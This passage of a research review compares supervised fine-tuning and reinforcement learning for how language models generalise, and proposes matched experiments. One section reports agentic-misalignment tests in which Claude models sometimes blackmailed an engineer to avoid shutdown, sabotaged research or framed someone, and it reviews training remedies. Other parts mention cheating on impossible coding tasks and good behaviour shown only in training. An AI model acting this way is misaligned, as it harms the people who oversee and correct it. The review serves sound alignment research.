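*Beyond SFT* (2025), a later study of open models, compared safety datasets containing long chains of thought and found mixed results for SFT. One dataset, STAR-1, made reasoning models safer, but two others helped little or made them less safe. Even when SFT improved safety, it often lowered scores on science and competition mathematics. The paper therefore argues for RL, though the variation between datasets is also a reason to look for better SFT examples.

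Adding RL after SFT does not necessarily remove unsafe behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applied SFT on a stronger model's reasoning and then GRPO, and traced unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the base model. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) warns that safety principles written only as detailed rules can make a model too strict or brittle, and proposes training on cases as well.

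### Approved actions and the reasons for them

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence on which examples of good conduct generalise. In *agentic misalignment* tests, a model using tools in a fictional company finds that it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude 4 models sometimes did this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*.

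They concluded that the safety training had a gap, because the great majority of it was ordinary chat RLHF without tool use. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. In the new setting, Claude seemed to fall back on its pretraining and act as an AI would in a dramatic story. It behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is one of the few reports on how far production RLHF carries over. The result was unfavourable, but it came from diagnosing a failure rather than from a controlled comparison with SFT.

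Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and used them for SFT on Claude Sonnet 4. For a second dataset, they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant's actions were equally acceptable, but it explained its reasons more often. In a third dataset, called "difficult advice", a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This dataset contained no scenarios like those in the tests. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

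| SFT data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, approved actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, actions with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, answers not rewritten | 3 million or so | 19% |

Training on approved actions alone helped surprisingly little, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for those actions helped far more. The advice data resembled the tests least, but it worked as well as 28 times as much data on scenarios similar to the tests. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment of misconduct.

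The last row shows that the advice data lost nearly all its benefit without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Rewriting may have improved the reasons given in the answers, but it may also have improved the advice itself. The experiment therefore shows that the quality of the answers matters greatly. The reasons are probably what produces the benefit, but that is an interpretation of the result.

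Training on scenarios similar to the test could also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This result is the closest parallel in this work to SFT on the card game.

Misconduct fell further when Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and paired it with very well-behaved answers. This trained the model to behave well despite pressure to do otherwise, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting.

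Anthropic also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, before any chat training. A large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Turning the documents into chat examples made them less effective, especially for recalling the constitution's contents. Vetter and colleagues found that documents were less effective than chat examples at spreading misconduct, but their documents were written by people, whereas Anthropic's were synthetic, described the intended character directly and were followed by a round of chat training.

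The gains persisted when Kutasov and colleagues ran RL for harmlessness on a smaller Claude model, and RL and the earlier training together improved the final model. In a separate RL experiment, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat environments. The model improved faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools did not help with the tasks. As in Sokoban, varying a task's surroundings helped behaviour carry over, this time under RL.

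Most of these comparisons used SFT because it was quicker to run. Kutasov and colleagues say that RL on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but give no figures. If that is right, the content of the training mattered more than the method.

### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether RL can spread good behaviour as widely as it spreads bad. They generated conversations that put fifteen traits under pressure, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded answers that showed those traits. These conversations made up 5% of an RL run. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of compute on standard RL data alone.

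The trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 separately built tests of safety, honesty and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty gains and three declines were statistically significant. On the 16 tests based on real user traffic, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. The model also refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%, but it did better on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused.

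A stricter version used only conversations about health. Its model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. But its score on the misalignment questions from Betley and colleagues rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, which could be chance.

In the most useful control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly. RL on the model's own answers to hard ethical questions therefore improved its conduct only when the reward targeted the right behaviour.

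They next fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice: one that had been through the new RL and a version from before RL. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after RL on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
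| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at health advice, but the harm spread far less in the model trained with RL. The traits may not be the reason. The other model had no RL training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long RL run might have had the same effect.

### When reinforcement learning selects the wrong character

If RL strengthens a character that the model already has, that character may behave well only in training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such a case on purpose in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used SFT to give Gemma 3 1B two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. After SFT, the model answered as each about half the time.

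Suppose character $i$ gives a share $w_i$ of the answers and earns an average reward $r_i$ in training, and RL can change only the shares. The earlier formula for RL's push on a single answer then applies to whole characters, so the push on character $i$'s logit is $w_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the overall average reward. In training on questions labelled A, Alice earns rewards and Bob earns none, so Alice's share grows regardless of how Alice would answer questions labelled B.

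The experiment went as the formula predicts. RL on label A raised accuracy there from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same pattern when the two characters reasoned in different languages instead of having different names. The experiment shows that RL with a perfectly accurate reward can make behaviour carry over less well if the SFT stage has tied good and bad behaviour together. The set-up is artificial, though, and doesn't show that ordinary SFT produces such characters.

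### From reasoning to values

The claim that SFT only memorises is even harder to defend for conduct than for mathematics. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code changed how GPT-4o answered questions about money and power, and fine-tuning on three million tokens of advice changed how Claude behaved when using tools. As with reasoning, the content of the examples can matter more than their number, and the effect of RL depends on the model it starts from.

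The claim that RL generalises better has much less support when applied to values. OpenAI's experiment on good traits did not include a model that learned the same traits through SFT, and Anthropic's comparison of reasons with actions gives no figures for RL. There is fairly strong evidence that on-policy training protects old skills, but no equivalent evidence for values, because the only test of resistance to harmful fine-tuning did not include an ordinary RL model for comparison.

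Almost none of this research uses human preferences. In the experiments where RL changed behaviour most, the reward came from graders following a researcher's instructions. Training on ordinary preference data, which rarely compares responses that differ in values, may have quite different effects.

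## Experiments that would separate the stages

Suppose a team trains one copy of a model on solutions by a stronger model and another copy with reinforcement learning, and the second copy does better on unfamiliar problems. That result alone can't show that reinforcement learning generalises better, because the two copies probably also differed in several of these ways:

- the prompts, and how much weight each prompt had in training
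- the number of answers to each prompt
- who wrote the answers (people, another model or the model in training)
- whether training used wrong answers as well as right ones
- the amount of computation
- the checkpoint from which training started
- how far training moved the model from that checkpoint

Three studies come close to a matched design. Chaudhry's *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with SFT on a model's own correct answers, using puzzles about sets of whole numbers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recall facts without writing out reasoning. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five.

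The next table shows which factors these studies and the main earlier ones held fixed. "No" means the researchers let the factor vary or didn't report matching it.

| Comparison | Prompts | Number of answers | Who wrote them | Wrong answers | Computation | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: SFT and RLHF | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chu and colleagues: SFT and RL | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
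| Huan and colleagues: SFT and RL | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues: SFT and RL | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues: SFT and RL | Yes | No | No | No | Steps only | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues: largest SFT sets and RL | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Gradients only | Yes |
| Geng and colleagues: SFT on preferred answers and DPO | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
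| Shenfeld and colleagues: SFT on fresh correct answers and GRPO | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chaudhry: SFT on own correct answers and GRPO | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues: SFT on fresh correct answers and GRPO | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues: SFT on fresh correct answers and GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Updates only | Yes |

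A "No" isn't always a fault, since the last four comparisons vary the use of wrong answers on purpose. None of the studies matched how far the models moved from their starting point, though Shenfeld and colleagues measured it. Equalising the distances with a KL penalty would change the methods under test, so it would be better to record the distance at every checkpoint and compare models that have moved equally far.

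SFT and GRPO can give different weight to the same prompts. SFT on a model's own correct answers gives more weight to easy prompts, because those produce the most correct answers. In Chaudhry's mixed set, a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers used for SFT. GRPO learns only from prompts where some of the model's answers are correct and others are wrong.

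*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* attributes RL's advantage in models that handle images to this selection of prompts, and proposes removing hard examples before SFT. Chaudhry tested a similar idea by limiting SFT to the 73 of 100 prompts that the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. The resulting model scored 2.7 points lower than the one trained on all the prompts, so the choice of prompts does not explain RL's advantage on these puzzles. But Chaudhry did not cap the number of answers per prompt, so easy prompts still had more weight.

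### Six arms with one change at a time

Matching every factor would leave nothing to compare, so a decisive experiment has to change them one at a time. It could use six versions of the same model, or arms:

| Arm | Answers used in training | Sampled again during training | Uses wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format control | A few dozen easy examples that show the answer format | No | No |
| Teacher SFT | Good answers by a stronger model | No | No |
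| Preferred-answer SFT | The starting model's own answers, where the reward favours them | No | No |
| Refreshed SFT | The same, but from the current model | Yes | No |
| DPO | The preferred answers, each paired with a rejected one | No | Yes |
| Online RL | All the current model's answers, scored by the same reward | Yes | Yes |

The other five arms would start from the format control's checkpoint, so that every model can already format an answer. The control's examples should come from an unrelated task, so that they teach little besides format. A base model with a few examples in its prompt would provide a second control that needs no further training. The five arms should use the same prompts, weighted equally, and the same number of answers per prompt where the method allows.

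The team would run the whole design twice on the same prompts, once with rewards from a program and once with rewards from a model trained on human comparisons. Any difference between the two runs would then come from the source of the reward. None of the studies in the table makes this comparison, so their RLVR results are only weak evidence about the effects of training on human preferences.

Comparing teacher SFT with the format control would show what example answers add beyond format. Comparing teacher SFT with preferred-answer SFT would show the effect of who wrote the answers, if both arms use only problems that the teacher and the starting model can both solve. Otherwise the teacher's answers would also cover harder problems.

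### What fresh answers add

Preferred-answer SFT and refreshed SFT differ only in whether the model keeps sampling new answers as it learns. Chaudhry ran a version of this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base and the 73 selected prompts. The model solved 67.3% of the test problems before training, 66.9% after SFT on answers sampled once, and 70.1% after SFT with three rounds of sampling. GRPO, which sampled new answers at each of its 300 steps, reached 77.8%.

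Three rounds of sampling recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead, or about 30%. That share is uncertain because the three-round version also trained on more answers for more steps, and running the same evaluation on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. The other 70% can't be attributed to any one cause, because GRPO used wrong answers and also had a higher learning rate, more samples and a hundred times as many refreshes.

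*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests freshness more cleanly. It compares two versions of training, both using the SFT loss on the model's own correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens. One version sampled new answers continually, while the other collected a new set only once every 50 steps. The paper concludes that fresh answers, more than the loss or the reward design, make such training effective. But the training was meant to shorten the model's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that fresh answers improve generalisation.

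### What wrong answers add

Refreshed SFT and online RL both learn from fresh samples, but only online RL makes wrong answers less likely. Yang and colleagues compared both with ordinary SFT and DPO on factual questions, after removing any test question that asked for a fact in the training data. The four methods had the following scores on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
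|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| SFT on fixed answers | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| SFT on fresh correct answers | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| RL | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

RL improved the scores by 13 to 16 points, far more than the combined gains from DPO and from SFT on fresh answers. This suggests that wrong answers help most when the model has just produced them, because they reflect its current mistakes. However, DPO barely improved Qwen's score even on the training questions, so Yang and colleagues may not have found DPO settings that let the model learn.

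Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed one ingredient of GRPO at a time and found that the importance of each depended on the size of the model. With 1.5 billion weights, average accuracy fell by 23 points when they removed fresh answers by replacing GRPO with DPO on fixed data, and by 12 when they removed wrong answers by training only on correct ones. With 14 billion weights, the losses were about 7 and 13 points. Fresh answers therefore mattered more than wrong answers in the small model but less in the large one, so a study of only one size would have produced a ranking that did not hold at the other.

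These results seem to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that fresh answers mattered and wrong ones did not, but that finding concerns why models forget old skills. The other studies measured how well models learned the skill they were trained on. Fresh answers may protect old skills while wrong answers help with the new one. Averaging results over old and new tasks would hide this difference.

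Comparing DPO with SFT on the preferred answers tests what the rejected answers add, without sampling new answers during training. This comparison is also the closest to the claim about preference optimisation. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) reports a small version for models that handle images, in which SFT used the preferred answers and DPO used the full pairs, with equal amounts of data. SFT learned the training format fastest. DPO did better when the test required a different format, and a combination of the two losses did best. Only the format changed between training and test, so the result supports the claim that DPO generalises better to new formats, but not that it generalises better in reasoning.

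The choice of metric can decide a comparison between SFT and DPO in advance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared the two using the same legal data and training budget. DPO scored 72.7% to SFT's 60.3% on one test, and 91.7% to 58.3% on another. But both tests measured whether the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which is what DPO trains a model to do, and the paper attributes the gap to this match. A fair test would score the answers each model writes.

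*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that when good preferred answers stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model, DPO is almost equivalent to SFT on the preferred answers with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. An extra control could therefore pair each preferred answer with a random sample from the starting model, whether good or bad. If this worked as well as ordinary DPO, the model would not be learning from how the reward scored the rejected answers.

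### Separating format from competence

A model can gain accuracy by answering better or by putting its answers where the scoring program looks for them. If $v$ is format validity and $c$ is the share of valid answers that are correct, accuracy is $v \times c$. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Valid answers | Correct among valid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
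| After SFT | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| After the second stage | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.637 |

The change in accuracy at each stage splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta(vc) = \bar{c}\,\Delta v + \bar{v}\,\Delta c$$

The bars mark averages of the values before and after the stage. SFT adds 0.275, all of it from validity. The second stage adds 0.162, of which 0.017 comes from validity and 0.145 from correctness. By these figures, SFT taught only format and the second stage taught mostly competence, which matches the popular summary.

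That conclusion could still be wrong, because the valid answers may come from easier questions. Suppose the base model gave valid answers to only the 40 easiest of 100 questions and got 20 right. Suppose it would get 12 of the other 60 right if it had to give valid answers. Its competence is then 32%, not 50%. After SFT, the model gives 95 valid answers and gets half of them right. If it would also get half of the remaining five right, its competence is 50%. SFT therefore raised competence by 18 points and reduced the loss from bad formatting from 12 points to 2.5, so about two-thirds of the gain that looked like format came from competence.

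Forcing the format avoids this problem. The experimenter lets the model reason freely, adds words such as "The answer is", and allows only the answer options as the next token. Every question then gets a valid answer, so all the models are scored on the same questions. The experimenter should also report the ordinary score, because users who can't force the format will still see the formatting errors.

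Real scores can depend just as heavily on format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models trained with RLVR on mathematics with their base models on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. On one question about average speed, the base model wrote that the answer was B, while the RL-trained model put the letter B in the box that models trained on mathematics often use for a final answer. Both were right, but a scoring program that read only the box marked the base model wrong.

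On 500 science questions, one scoring program measured a gain of 30.6 points from RL. A second program, which also recognised answers in the text, measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs. Across three tests and four pairs of models with 7 billion weights, switching to the second program reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain was due to format. When language models extracted the answers instead, that share was 77%.

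Lyu used new prompts in these evaluations and did not re-score published results, so we can't apply the 82% to the literature as a whole. For a pair of 32-billion-weight models trained with a different recipe, the share was 2%, with a wide margin of error. The base model in that pair already used the box when asked.

Scoring outputs more leniently doesn't help if the model never states an answer. With one prompt that Lyu tried, a base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs. In that case, forcing the model to use the answer format would be more informative than improving the scoring program.

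Discarding the invalid answers causes a different error. In the study by Venkatkrishna and colleagues, the DPO model with 1.5 billion weights gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, and it did worse than guessing when they counted unreadable verdicts as wrong. A second measure, based on ranking the programs, excluded unreadable verdicts, and on that measure the same model was the best for its size on the hardest test set. Venkatkrishna and colleagues rightly treat that ranking score as noise.

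A reward for format alone is also a useful control for online RL. Chaudhry rewarded one model for stating an explicit answer, whether or not it was correct. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, compared with 70–77% for models rewarded for correctness. With greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable token, accuracy fell slightly, from 67.3% to 63.7%. Format could therefore account for at least half of RL's gain with random sampling, but none of it with greedy decoding. This control was run only once, but it shows why experiments need to measure both.

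### What each position predicts

With these arms and with the format forced, the main positions predict different results.

| Position | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT teaches only format | Teacher SFT does no better than the format control | Teacher SFT does clearly better on new problems |
| SFT memorises its training rule | The SFT arms follow the old rule when the prompt changes it, even after training on varied prompts | An SFT arm follows new rules as well as online RL does |
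| Preference optimisation generalises better | With human preferences as the reward, DPO and online RL beat preferred-answer SFT, and by more on unfamiliar prompts | Their lead disappears or shrinks on unfamiliar prompts |
| Fresh answers explain RL's advantage | Refreshed SFT matches online RL | Online RL stays ahead when both sample equally often |
| Wrong answers explain RL's advantage | DPO beats preferred-answer SFT, and online RL beats refreshed SFT | Neither arm gains from wrong answers |
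| RL only selects existing abilities | Online RL raises accuracy on one attempt but not on hundreds | Online RL finds sound solutions that the starting model never produces in a very large number of attempts |

Existing results suggest that fresh answers alone don't explain RL's advantage over SFT, at least on the skill being trained. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, RL scored 7 to 12 points higher on Natural Questions than SFT trained on fresh correct answers. Wrong answers alone don't explain the advantage either, since DPO on fixed pairs gained so little. The combination of the two is the most likely explanation, but both studies that removed each one separately used correctness as the reward.

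Results from sampling many attempts per problem favour the view that RL selects among answers the model could already produce. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model solved 98% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Yang and colleagues found that with 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the facts that RL had made reliable. Neither result rules out new abilities on harder problems, and the base model's 98% in Chaudhry's test left almost no room for any to show.

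The prediction about preference optimisation has the weakest evidence, since none of the near-matched studies used human preferences. DPO could have a smaller generalisation gap simply because the model learned less in training, so the experiment should compare the arms at checkpoints with equal scores on familiar prompts.

Researchers should write down such predictions before training, along with the size of difference that would count. Chaudhry did this, counting a difference only if it was more than twice the typical variation between training runs and had the same direction on harder problems. One prediction was that selecting prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage over SFT, but the result refuted it. Chaudhry added the three-round version of SFT after seeing the main results, so that comparison is more exploratory.

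### Runs, training length and model size

Training the same model twice with different random seeds can give quite different scores. Chaudhry's three GRPO runs on easy prompts ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%. With three runs per arm and that much variation in one arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about 2.3 points, so a real lead of four points could easily go undetected. Five or more runs per arm would be safer. The SFT arms also need newly sampled answers for each run, because Chaudhry's SFT runs all shared one set and so probably varied too little.

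Both methods need proper tuning. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for SFT on each set of prompts and took GRPO's settings from earlier work, so GRPO's lead is unlikely to come from poor tuning of SFT. An early version of the SFT code did not train the model to end its answers, and 36% of its answers on the validation problems hit the length limit before Chaudhry corrected the code. Even after tuning, SFT on answers sampled once hardly improved on the base model. If a model hasn't learned the training task, testing it on other tasks reveals little about how well the training method generalises.

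The experimenter should save checkpoints throughout training and report results for all of them, because a single checkpoint could make SFT look either helpful or harmful. Ren and colleagues found that SFT can look harmful early in training and helpful later, while the card-game experiments found the reverse.

The length limit also needs to be high enough for models to finish their answers. On Chaudhry's harder problems, between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' answers hit the limit, too many to tell which method generalised better. On the ordinary test problems, Chaudhry checked the worst case for GRPO by counting every cut-off SFT answer as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, and GRPO still led by 6 to 8 points.

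At least three model sizes are necessary because the ranking of the ingredients changed with model size in the study by Venkatkrishna and colleagues. The largest should be well above the 7 or 8 billion weights typical in this literature. Yang and colleagues showed that part of the design is possible at that scale. They ran RL on a 72-billion-weight model and raised its score from 34.6% to 49.6%, but compared RL with SFT and DPO only on the smaller models. Chaudhry's whole study took about 253 GPU-hours, so the full set of arms is feasible at small sizes.

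### Kinds of shift and kinds of judge

A method can handle some changes and not others, so the unfamiliar tests should include a new rule at the same difficulty, harder problems under the old rule, a new subject and a reworded prompt. Also scoring the new-rule answers under the old rule, as in the fake-environment test, would show whether a failing model had lost the skill or ignored the instruction.

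Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested three changes: programs by stronger models, wrong programs that were nearly correct, and programs with misleading edits. Among models with 14 billion weights, GRPO clearly beat DPO on average, but on the nearly correct programs DPO scored 67.6% and GRPO 66.8%. Testing only the nearly correct programs would have suggested that fresh answers don't matter.

A program should check the answers wherever it can. Summaries, advice and most of what people want from an assistant need a model judge, but it should not be the model that supplied the reward in training. Yang and colleagues used one model for both jobs because many correct answers are worded differently from the reference. They compared its judgements with people's on 200 answers. Agreement rose from 89% before RL to 95% after it, and the judge never accepted an answer that people rejected. This is good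 evidence that their models did not learn to fool the judge, but their answers were short and factual, which makes them much easier to judge than a page of advice.

For open-ended answers, people should judge a sample from every arm without knowing which method produced each answer. Reliably distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 prompts per model, and detecting a ten-point difference between two generalisation gaps takes about twice that number on each test set. The human check by Kirk and colleagues covered only 25 prompts per test set.
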